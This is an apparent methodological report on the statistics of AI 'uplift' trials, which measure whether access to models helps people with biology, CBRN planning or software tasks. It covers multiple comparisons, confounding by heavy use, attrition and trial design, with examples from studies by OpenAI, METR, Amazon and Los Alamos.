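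Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks besides the main outcome. They argued that each task measures a separate skill, so an adjustment would be too strict. That is defensible for someone who only wants to know whether models help with cell culture. But anyone who picks out cell culture because it had the lowest P value should allow for the other three tasks. If models affected none of the four tasks and the results were independent, at least one would have a P value of 0.059 or lower about 22% of the time. The main outcome needs no such allowance, because the researchers chose it before the trial.

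### Why the best of many results is too good

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, runs each one 20 times, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. Chance alone will make some prompts look better than others. On average, the best-scoring prompt will succeed in about 50% of its runs, but if the evaluator runs it again, the expected rate is 30%.

Evaluators still have good reason to look for the best prompt, since an attacker would do the same. But they should estimate how well it works from runs they didn't use to choose it.

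Selecting significant results has the same effect. In the earlier example of 50 people per group, the true success rates were 10% without assistance and 20% with it. If five unassisted people succeed, as expected, at least 13 assisted people must succeed for the result to be significant. The measured ratio would then be at least 2.6, although the true ratio is 2. Small studies that find a danger therefore tend to exaggerate it, and a larger study that finds a smaller effect doesn't necessarily contradict them.

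### The dispute over OpenAI's study

The 2024 study by OpenAI led to a public argument about corrections for multiple comparisons. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. In each group, 25 randomly chosen people could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists with access to GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

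OpenAI compared the groups on five measures, including accuracy, completeness and time taken, for each of five tasks and two kinds of participant, making 50 comparisons. No difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only that measure and so made no correction.

If the correction covered all 50 comparisons, the threshold for each was 0.001. With 25 people per group and a test that counts only differences in the model's favour, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the usual threshold of 0.05. At 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, so only a very large effect would have been likely to pass.

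Some readers took the result to mean that there was no danger. A February 2024 post on the forum LessWrong was headlined *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks, although its text acknowledged that the study was too small to detect small effects. Its author later added a note about an objection from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University.

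Marcus argued that a Bonferroni correction suits a search through many unrelated outcomes with no clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and he thought it should have tested that directly. He also pointed out that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it.

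He was right about the main question. Total accuracy was the natural outcome to choose in advance, and choosing it would have led the study to report a significant gain. His other two arguments are weaker. The coin-toss calculation does not apply because the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong biologists could have put their group ahead on every one. The fourfold difference depends on five people who succeeded, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 17% of the time. He also chose that difference from several tasks because it was striking, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against that kind of selection.

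OpenAI had already warned in its report that standard statistical methods aim to limit false alarms, while a missed danger may do far more harm. It concluded that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked whether researchers running such studies should look beyond statistical significance altogether.

### Confirming a result with new data

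Marcus proposed a follow-up with more experts and a single test chosen in advance. This is the best way to settle such a dispute, because a single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The first study can search widely and treat every promising result as a lead. The evaluators then write down one comparison, one outcome and one threshold before collecting new data.

The second stage removes most flukes. On any one outcome, a useless model has a 5% chance of passing each test, so it passes both 0.25% of the time, the same rate as under a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. A real effect that each stage has an 80% chance of detecting will pass both 64% of the time, compared with 41% if the evaluators used the correction instead. The second stage takes little extra work because the evaluators repeat only the one or two comparisons that passed the first. They could further raise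 the chance of detecting a real effect by making the first threshold more lenient and the second study larger.

To find out whether they happened to pick tasks that suited the model, evaluators need tasks they have not used before. Repeating the same tasks only shows whether the model was lucky in its first runs. Evaluators should also plan the second study for a smaller effect than the first one found, because the first estimate is probably too high. Otherwise, they will recruit too few people and may get another ambiguous result.

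A confirmatory run of a model working alone may take a few hours or days. A laboratory trial takes months, and developers may have replaced the models tested in a second trial by the time it finishes.

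## When only heavy users succeed

When an uplift trial finds no clear benefit on average, researchers may notice that the people who used the model most did well. The trial randomly assigned only access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it, so random assignment does not support the conclusion that the model works for anyone who uses it enough.

Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not is fair, because chance alone decided who had access. But heavy and light users within the assisted group may have differed before they used the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations, where AI use and performance may rise together because the people who adopted AI were more motivated or because something else changed at the same time.

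### A false slope and a hidden effect

Suppose 100 people have access to a model, 50 of them able and 50 less able. In the first example, the model is useless. Able people succeed 30% of the time and less able people 5%, however much they use it. But 80% of the able people use it heavily, compared with 20% of the less able people.

In the second example, heavy use of the model adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of success. This time, 80% of the less able people use it heavily, compared with 20% of the able people. The table gives the expected number of successes, so some are fractions.

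| | Useless model, heavy users | Useless model, light users | Helpful model, heavy users | Helpful model, light users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Less able | 0.5 of 10 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.5 of 10 (5%) |
| Everyone | 12.5 of 50 (25%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 12.5 of 50 (25%) |

With the useless model, heavy users succeed two and a half times as often as light users. With the helpful one, heavy users do worse than light users, even though heavy use helped every one of them. Success can therefore rise with use when the model has no effect, and stay flat or fall with use when the model helps.

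Adding a group without access to the model would avoid both mistakes. If light use does nothing, that group would succeed 17.5% of the time in both examples. People with access average 17.5% in the first example and 22.5% in the second, so a large enough trial would show no benefit from access in the first and a gain of 5 percentage points in the second.

The same error occurs if the evaluators compare only the heavy users with the unassisted group. In the first example, the useless model then appears to add 7.5 points. The light users' scores are a clue to the error, because they are 7.5 points lower than those of people with no model. It is more likely that heavy and light users differed from the start than that light use lowered scores.

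The heavy users' successes are still real, and they matter to an evaluator worried about capable, determined attackers because they show what such people can achieve with the model. The fair comparison is with equally capable and determined people without the model.

### Other reasons why heavy users do well

Motivation can produce the same false slope as skill. One example comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, report that among men given a placebo, five-year survival was 10.9 percentage points higher for those who took at least 80% of their pills than for those who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the gap must have come mostly from differences between the men. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study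 that linked taking a placebo faithfully to better outcomes for car and workplace accidents.

Heavy users may also have spent more time on the task. Somebody who works for 150 hours will usually send more prompts and get more practice than somebody who works for 50. Dividing usage by hours worked helps, but it can remove part of the model's effect if the model is what kept the person working.

In a trial that allows repeated attempts, the prompt count is partly a count of attempts. Suppose the model is useless, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and everyone sends 20 prompts per attempt. People willing to try up to ten times have a 65% chance of succeeding and send about 130 prompts on average. People who give up after two tries have a 19% chance and send about 38. Among equally persistent people, those who succeed send fewer prompts than those who fail, because they stop once they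 succeed.

Success can also lead people to use the model more. A person whose first answer from the model works has a reason to come back, while one who gets two useless replies may switch to YouTube. If researchers count prompts over the whole trial, they will also include prompts that people sent after they had succeeded.

People who drop out in the first week use the model very little and nearly always fail, which makes light use look ineffective. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants who dropped out or attended poorly were more likely to fail, even in the internet group. In that group, 40 of the 64 regular attenders completed the cell-culture task, compared with two of the other 12. If the researchers had counted total web searches, they would probably have found that heavy searchers did better.

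Finally, analysts may choose the definition of a heavy user after seeing the results. Suppose usage has no connection with success, and an analyst ranks participants by usage and tries a cut-off at every tenth of the ranking. At least one of the nine comparisons will have a P value below 0.05 roughly one time in four. If the report mentions only that cut-off, readers cannot tell that the analyst tried others. The analyst should fix the cut-off in advance or, better, analyse usage as a continuous quantity, because a cut-off discards information.

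### Usage in the Active Site trial

Participants with access to models in the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues tested whether usage predicted success at cell culture, the only core task with enough successes for such an analysis. They added this part of the analysis after they learned who was in which group.

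The odds ratio was 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra tokens per session, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73. A standard deviation measures how much usage typically varied between people. For uploaded images, which participants could use to show the model their cells or equipment, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

The researchers wrote that heavier users "did not perform better", which they took as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. They suggested that using a model well may take more prompting skill than people learned in four hours of training. That may be true, but the usage data are weak evidence for it.

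When usage is measured in tokens, the best estimate is that heavier users performed somewhat better. If the assisted group's overall success rate of about 69% was also the rate at average usage, an odds ratio of 1.39 implies a rate of about 75% for someone one standard deviation above average and 61% for someone one standard deviation below. The top of the interval implies a very strong relationship, with rates of 86% and 45%, while the bottom implies that heavier users did worse. The interval's width suggests that the analysis had only about an even chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2.

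The measures of dose were also crude. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so tokens per session probably included tokens spent on DNA assembly and other work unrelated to growing cells. Someone who spent hours arguing with a chatbot about its poor advice on DNA assembly would look like a heavy user. Errors in measuring dose that are unrelated to success tend to flatten the slope between the two, so a real relationship could look weaker than it was.

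The image counts covered OpenAI's and Google's models but not Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens, because the researchers could not export files from Claude's records. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, cites the 40% of participants who never uploaded an image as a possible sign that people were slow to learn how to use the models. The true share may be lower, since anyone who sent images only to Claude would count as never having sent one.

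A flat slope would be ambiguous even if it were measured precisely. Extra use may have done nothing, or its benefit may have been hidden because struggling participants used the models more, as in the second worked example. Benefits might also level off. If the first few hundred prompts supplied most of the useful advice, access could matter a great deal even though further use added little.

Other results from the trial show that participants' traits and habits, rather than their token use, could easily explain their success. Each additional standard deviation of non-verbal reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94). In the internet group, each additional standard deviation of YouTube searching was associated with an odds ratio of 1.62 (0.99 to 2.67), a steeper slope than the one for tokens. YouTube may have helped, or keener participants may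 have searched more. A steep slope for tokens would be ambiguous in the same way.

The usage data therefore don't establish a dose-response relationship, and they are at most weak evidence against one. They do make it unlikely that observed success rises extremely steeply with use. Because of confounding, however, they don't put the same limit on the effect of using the model more.

### The result among regular attenders

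Hong and colleagues also repeated their main comparisons among the 128 people who completed the study as planned. In this group, 79.7% of people with models completed the cell-culture task, compared with 62.5% of people without them. The difference was statistically significant (one-sided P = 0.025), whereas the intention-to-treat result had just missed significance (P = 0.059). This difference could look like evidence that models help people who take the work seriously.

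| Cell culture | With models | Internet only | Gap | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |
| People left out | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | −1.3 points | 0.92 (not calculated) | Not calculated |

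The risk ratio barely changed. Leaving out 25 people removed two successes from each group, so the assisted group still had 11 more successes. That lead is a larger share of a smaller group, so the gap in percentage points widened and the P value fell. Among the attenders, a two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.05, the usual threshold. Treating 0.059 as a failure and 0.025 as a success would be a mistake, because the effect is almost the same in both analyses.

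The result concerns people who kept coming to the laboratory, not heavy users. Participants needed only one recorded interaction to count as having used their assigned tools, so a person could attend all 39 sessions, ask a model one question and still qualify.

Comparing only the attenders has the same weakness as comparing only the people who reached the hands-on step of DNA assembly. Access to a model could have affected who stayed, so the comparison could understate or exaggerate the benefit. The groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12), which is mildly reassuring, but the people who stayed may still not be comparable if, for example, one group's dropouts quit because of bad advice and the other's quit out of boredom.

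The inclusion rule could also have biased the analysis. People who missed too many sessions still qualified if they finished all five tasks, so success itself could put someone in the analysis. This can have made little difference here, because only nine people completed even the three core tasks, and the people in this analysis attended 38.9 of the 39 sessions on average.

The analysis of people who attended is a useful check that early departures did not hide a much larger benefit. The estimate of 1.25 for everyone assigned is still the better measure of the effect of giving people access.

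### When the keenest users refuse to take part

AI use can also distort a trial before it begins. In a study of experienced software developers in early 2025, METR found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. In August 2025, it began a second study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

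By then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR (2026) concluded that these choices had made the results unreliable. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

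Despite these choices, the comparison is fair for the tasks that developers submitted. But those tasks left out the ones on which AI would have helped most, so the measured average probably understates the gain across all of these developers' work. The measured gains were small and uncertain. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among developers who returned from the first study (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

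Developers were also less likely to finish some tasks when randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way. This distorts the comparison of completion times. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other half take 4 hours with it and 10 without. AI halves the average time, from 6 hours to 3. But if developers abandon every long task when they can't use AI, the completed tasks average 2 hours without AI and 3 with it, so AI appears to slow people down.

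METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but it can tell little from its data about how far below the truth they are. Its options for a new design include shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to pick tasks based on whether they could use AI, but even more AI enthusiasts might refuse to join, and the study would have less statistical power.

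The same problem may affect trials of dangerous capabilities as chatbots become part of ordinary work. People who agree to a trial that might leave them without a model for eight weeks may be those who expect the least from one, and they may also be the least skilled at using one. An evaluator could then find little uplift because the most proficient users had not enrolled.

### What adjustment can recover

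If researchers have measured a confounder well, they can compare heavy and light users who match on it. In the first worked example, able heavy users and able light users both succeed 30% of the time, so the false slope disappears. In the second, heavy users' success rate is 10 percentage points higher than light users' among both the able and the less able, so the comparison reveals the hidden effect.

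Another method is to give more weight to people whose usage was unusual for their ability. In the first example, one in five able people was a light user, so each able light user counts five times. The other four in five were heavy users, so each of those counts 1.25 times. After weighting the less able people the same way, heavy and light users each represent 50 able and 50 less able people. Both groups then succeed 17.5% of the time.

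Real measures of ability are much less accurate than this. Suppose a test puts 80% of people in the right ability group, and its errors are unrelated to usage. Adjusting for the test result shrinks the false gap in the first example only from 15 points to 11. Even a test that is right 90% of the time leaves a gap of 7 points. An analyst who reports adjusting for skill may therefore have removed only a small part of the false gap.

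*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjusting for traits that existed before the exposure and affect the exposure, the outcome or both. It excludes traits that affect only the exposure, because adjusting for them can worsen the remaining bias. Researchers should also avoid simply adjusting for anything the exposure may have changed. If early advice from a model helps someone make good progress by week four, adjusting for that progress removes part of the benefit the researchers are trying to measure.

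In the Active Site trial, only 127 of the 153 participants took the reasoning test, which was given at the end. Eight weeks in a laboratory probably did not change people's reasoning much, but tired or discouraged people may have scored lower, and those who quit may have no score. The researchers collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session. This delay matters little for questions about past experience, but early success or failure could already have affected people's confidence.

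Baseline measures are more useful for testing whether access helped one kind of person more than another, because access is still randomly assigned within each kind. Hong and colleagues did this for earlier experience with language models. The odds ratio for access was multiplied by 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) for each additional standard deviation of experience. They therefore found no sign that experienced users benefited more, though the interval is wide and people rated their own experience.

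Dated usage records would let researchers count only the prompts that people sent before they succeeded. This would exclude use that followed success, but early progress could still have encouraged both more use and later success. To account for that progress, researchers need repeated measurements of how people were doing, which the Coronary Drug Project had. For 2,787 men, Murray and Hernán used 39 measurements from the start of the trial, most of which clinicians repeated every four months. Weighting the men according to these records reduced the false survival gap to 0.01 points in their main analysis.

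This is encouraging, but the 95% interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points, and an analysis of 77 people using a chatbot would have far less data. Murray and Hernán also knew that the true effect should be close to zero, because they were studying a placebo. Nobody knows the true effect of using a model, so researchers cannot tell when they have adjusted enough.

They can borrow part of the idea by testing an outcome that the model could not have affected. For example, they could give everyone a short practical test before the trial and see whether the future heavy users already did better. If so, at least part of any later difference probably comes from the people rather than the model. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the test might miss differences in persistence or free time.

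When a confounder is missing altogether, sensitivity analysis can show how strong it would have to be. One common measure is the E-value. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Heavy users of the useless model had a risk ratio of 2.5 for success, which gives an E-value of 4.4. A hidden trait could therefore explain the whole result if it had risk ratios of 4.4 with both heavy use and success. Even an E-value this large doesn't rule out a hidden trait, and in this example ability explains the whole result. Heavy users were four times as likely as light users to be able, and able people were six times as likely as others to succeed. The link with usage was slightly weaker than 4.4, but the stronger link with success made up for it.

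For the token result in the Active Site trial, the E-value is only about 1.6, after the correction that Inoue and colleagues recommend for odds ratios when success is common. A modest difference in ability or persistence could have produced the whole estimate. The interval includes no relationship, so the result would be fragile even without confounding. An E-value also covers only confounders, not the possibility that success causes usage or that somebody chose the cut-off after seeing the data.

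Selection into a trial needs a different calculation. Analysts estimate what the result would be if the missing people and tasks resembled the ones that benefited most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, does this for METR's second study. It deliberately favours the tasks and developers with large gains, which raises the estimated speedup from about 6% to about 20%. The post does not present 20% as a best guess, and METR's data cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

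## Experiments that show whether access to a model causes better results

Adjustment removes only the differences researchers have measured, whereas random assignment makes it fair to compare everyone who had access to a model with everyone who did not. The designers of an uplift trial still have to make sure this comparison answers their question.

### Choosing the effect, the people and the comparison

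The designers should first write down the effect they want to estimate, such as "the change in a biology undergraduate's chance of completing this task within eight weeks if we add this model to ordinary internet access". If they change the person, the task, the deadline or the alternative to the model, they are measuring a different effect.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. RAND published an earlier version in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they would do after a few more years of practice with AI. Most trials measure today's users, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how well the more practised users would do.

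Nobody can recruit real attackers, so trials use stand-ins such as students, whose motives and constraints are different. Designers also choose less representative participants to save money. One interviewee had studied law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Paying participants for success makes their motivation more realistic, but it gives those without access to the model a reason to cheat.

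The choice of comparison can change the answer even more. Suppose 5% of people succeed with the internet alone, 9% with last year's model and 10% with the new one. The new model doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone but raises it only 1.1-fold compared with the old model. If anyone can already download the old model, the smaller figure is a fair estimate of what releasing the new one would add. But ten releases that each raised success 1.1-fold would together raise it 2.6-fold, even though no single comparison would look alarming. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three groups (internet only, old model and new model) would measure both effects.

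### Keeping the comparison fair

Random assignment can still produce groups with unequal skill when a trial is small. If 10 of 40 recruits are skilled, randomly splitting the recruits into two groups of 20 puts seven or more of the skilled ones in the same group about 27% of the time. To prevent this, researchers can sort recruits by skill and then randomise within each level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends doing this for both subject expertise and experience with AI.

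The researchers then have to keep the model away from the comparison group, which is much harder than withholding an experimental drug. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops, blocked chatbots on the devices and the network, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. People in the internet group could read discussion forums but not post on them. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted to occasionally using AI. Even if all four got the full benefit of a model, this would have shrunk the measured effect by only about 5%. But people may not admit to cheating. Paskov and colleagues report suggestions to offer an amnesty at the end and to schedule the groups at different times.

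Leakage and lack of interest in the model both dilute the result. If use is all-or-nothing and access matters only because it leads to use, then

measured gap = effect of use × (share using the model in the assisted group − share using it in the comparison group)

Suppose 80% of the assisted group use the model, 10% of the comparison group get hold of one, and the measured gap is 7 percentage points. Dividing 7 by 0.7, the difference between 80% and 10%, gives an effect of 10 points among people who use the model only if the trial gives them access. The 7-point gap is the intention-to-treat result and should be the main one, because it doesn't depend on either assumption.

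Participants know whether they have the model, though assessors can work without knowing who had it. Someone who expects a chatbot to make them capable may try harder. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to isolate the quality of the model's advice, but it matters less in a misuse study because a real attacker would also know that they had a chatbot.

Before collecting data, researchers should register the main outcome, the analysis and the result that would count as dangerous. Published advice conflicts on how strict the significance threshold should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.005 for new claims about AI, because false alarms could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.05, recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected P values. Their advice is better for decisions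 about safeguards, because a trial with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 50% power at 0.005 and would miss about half of the dangers it was designed to detect.

### The Amazon study

Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights applied a rule of this kind in one of the largest uplift studies so far. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report results from 527 "red teams", each a single participant who planned an attack from a fictional attacker's point of view. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon harms people with radiation but without a nuclear explosion.)

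Participants needed a little relevant education but could not be experts. In the chemical part, for example, they had to have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have a degree in one. The nuclear part had no minimum. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts partly because their existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. This is mistaken, because an equally skilled comparison group would cancel that ability out. Their sounder reason was that the safety frameworks they worked from are mostly concerned with people who could not pose a serious threat without AI. The study therefore did not measure how much the model would help a trained chemist.

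Each weapon type had three groups of roughly 35 to 50 people:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Planned with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control only | Planned with a search engine | Did not return |
| Treatment only | Planned with the model | Did not return |

The researchers measured how much the model helped people make a plan from scratch by comparing the treatment-only group with everyone who had planned without the model. They measured how much it helped people revise a plan by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after the second day. Technical and operational experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Facilitators had already removed remarks that would have revealed this.

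A weapon type met the rule for "material uplift" if at least one measure improved enough in both comparisons. The improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range (one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability).

Only the radiological plans met the rule. The chemical plans showed some operational improvement when people revised them with the model but no technical uplift, and the biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, so the quality of its instruction did not predict how much the model helped.

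The researchers also checked whether the assisted plans seemed likely to work. They took the average probability of success estimated by each panel of experts, used the lower of the two, and compared it with the success rate of past plots:

| Weapon type | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or nuclear material | Limit based on past plots |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 7% | 26% |
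| Radiological | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 17% |

The radiological plans had the highest estimate but also by far the lowest limit, which the chemical and nuclear plans would have exceeded too. That limit came from 3 successes in 42 known plots, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1.5% and 19.5%. The check also had no comparison group, so it measured how good the assisted plans looked, not how much the model had improved them.

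### How far the Amazon results can be trusted

The revision comparison has a serious flaw, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group also had four more hours and a break before revising, so some of its improvement might have happened with a search engine alone. If the control-only group had come back to revise without the model, the researchers could have subtracted its improvement from the crossover group's. This would have added only about 18% to the participants' total hours.

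The comparison of plans made from scratch is much cleaner, and the written account of the radiological result is mainly about technical gains in those plans. But the comparison also has weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but they describe balancing the groups by experience with language models, not a random draw. They also analysed only "usable" plans. If access to the model affected who produced a usable plan, the groups may no longer be comparable.

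For the other three weapon types, the main worry is that the rule could miss a real danger. It required a weapon type to pass in both comparisons, but a model that helps an attacker write a good plan from scratch can be dangerous even if it doesn't help with revision. With groups of this size, the experiment would usually detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, even before the correction for multiple comparisons.

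The rule's 10-point minimum can miss large relative increases when success is unlikely. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 1% to 10% would not trigger the rule, because this tenfold increase is only nine percentage points. Technical experts gave the assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Neither measure could have shown a 10-point gain, even if the unassisted plans had scored zero. Other measures, such as accuracy, could still have triggered the rule, but the result is less reassuring than "no material uplift" suggests. A rule for rare outcomes should include a ratio as well as a minimum difference.

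All of these scores are opinions about plans that nobody carried out, because doing so would be unsafe. Blinding helps, but experts may still give a high score to a complete, confidently written plan with a mistake that would make it fail. The two panels also disagreed widely. For the assisted biological plans, operational experts put the chance of mass casualties at 19.6%, more than seven times the technical experts' estimate. Participants had hours to plan, whereas an attacker might have months, so the plans could also understate what an attacker would achieve. Researchers could partly test the experts' judgement by having people carry out harmless versions of individual steps and checking whether steps from higher-scoring plans worked more often.

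In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data and content filters before release. Gupta and colleagues report that the altered model no longer met the rule. They do not give the size of the retest, so readers cannot tell how likely it was to detect any remaining uplift.

### Crossover designs and carry-over

Despite its name, Amazon's crossover group was not a full crossover design. In a full design, each person works both with and without the model, and chance decides which comes first. Each person is then their own comparison, which removes stable differences in skill. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, the number of people needed, as a share of the number in an ordinary two-group trial, is

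(1 − ρ) ÷ 2

With a correlation of 0.6, 20 people can do the work of 100.

Randomising the order also accounts for the effect of practice. Suppose the average score is 50, access to the model adds 10 points, and practice adds 6 points to everyone's score on their second task.

| Order | With the model | Without the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Model second | 66 | 50 | 16 |

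The average difference is 10, which is correct. If everyone had used the model second, as in Amazon's revision comparison, the researchers would have reported 16.

Carry-over, an effect of the first condition that lasts into the second, is harder to remove. In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the drug to leave the body, but people remember what a chatbot taught them. If what they learned adds 8 points to their later work without the model, the people who used it first score 64 without it, and their difference becomes −4. The average falls to 6, so the trial understates the effect by half the carry-over.

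Using a different task in each period reduces carry-over, but participants still keep general skills, such as knowing how to look for a fault. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten novices alternated between conditions for two months, so they may have used what they learned from the models in their unassisted work. Crossover designs therefore suit short, separate questions much better than a long laboratory project. If carry-over looks likely, researchers can compare results from the first period only, but they then lose the advantage of needing fewer participants.

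### The Los Alamos pilot

The laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* was far too small to measure uplift, but it shows what close observation can add. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1. Participants had three days and up to two attempts to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

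On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After both attempts, tests confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the product. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so these results do not show what novices can do without expert help.

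The daily records were more useful than the totals. Nine of the ten people passed the first day on their first attempt, but five of those nine failed the second day. A larger trial could therefore spend less effort on the first day's work and look closely at what goes wrong on the second.

Watching volunteers work in early sessions also exposed problems with the model. A version of ChatGPT that could see and talk often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found its voice and video features distracting and went back to text. The researchers switched to o1 before the main pilot, and users then complained that its answers were too long. A large trial that started with the talking version might have shown little uplift because of a fault that the early sessions were enough to reveal.

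Formal hypothesis testing can make sense for uplift studies, although the researchers conclude that it does not, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. Random assignment is designed to cope with variation between people. Observation can explain why a person failed, but not how often they would have failed without the model. A small observed study is best used to find faults and choose outcomes before a larger trial.

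### Measuring progress when few people finish

*Measuring skill-based uplift* recommends tasks so hard that almost nobody without a model can finish them, because an easy task leaves no room for improvement. But if almost nobody finishes with a model either, the trial will be inconclusive. Scoring intermediate steps can help. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of people who finish takes about 430 people per group. If 40% of the comparison group and 55% of the assisted group reach an earlier step, about 170 per group are enough to detect the difference.

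The researchers should choose in advance a step that a person cannot pass by guessing or asking for everything. They also need a reason to think that reaching that step makes the harm more likely. A model that helps everyone start sooner may make no difference if they all get stuck at the same later step.

Testing each step separately can show where a model helps, but the people who reach a late step may no longer be comparable between groups. *Measuring skill-based uplift* suggests letting everyone attempt each segment even if they failed the one before. For example, researchers could give everyone the same correctly prepared sample at the start of the second day, so the comparison again includes everyone they randomly assigned. But people who used a model on the first day may have learned more. To measure only the model's effect on the second day, researchers can randomly assign access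 again that morning.

### Tasks with known answers

A trial may find no uplift because the model doesn't help or because the trial couldn't detect the help it gave. Researchers can distinguish these by including a task on which the model is known to help, such as having people who cannot code write a short program. If the assisted group does no better on this task either, participants may have ignored the model, or the comparison group may have secretly used one.

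A practical test before anyone has access can show whether the groups were unequal from the start, as it can with heavy and light users. If the groups score about the same on that test but differ on a later test of a skill that access to the model shouldn't affect, the difference might come from motivation or biased scoring.

The materials need a similar check. At Los Alamos, a technician completed the procedure with the supplied materials before the participants started. A bad batch could otherwise have made everyone fail and hidden any benefit from the model. For written plans, researchers can test the assessors with a few plans of known quality, as they would test an automated judge.

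None of these controls proves that the trial could detect uplift on the dangerous task. A model that easily writes a beginner's program may still give subtly bad laboratory advice, and people may follow the model's help on one task but not the other.

### Testing access and training together

A study may find no uplift on average because people did not know how to use the model. In its simplest form, a factorial design can test this by randomly assigning access to the model and, separately, several days of training in how to question it and check its answers. The table gives invented success rates.

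| | Internet only | Internet and model | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| With training | 12% | 35% | 23 points |

An ordinary trial of untrained people would have found the 5-point gain but missed the much larger gain among trained people. People without the model should also get the training, because general advice and extra attention may help them too. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course before randomisation. This was fair to both groups, but it meant the trial could not measure how much the course mattered.

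*Principles and Guidelines* notes that detecting a difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size. This is because each gain is estimated from only half the participants, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from another adds their uncertainty. If the difference is half as large as the average gain, the trial needs about 16 times as many people.

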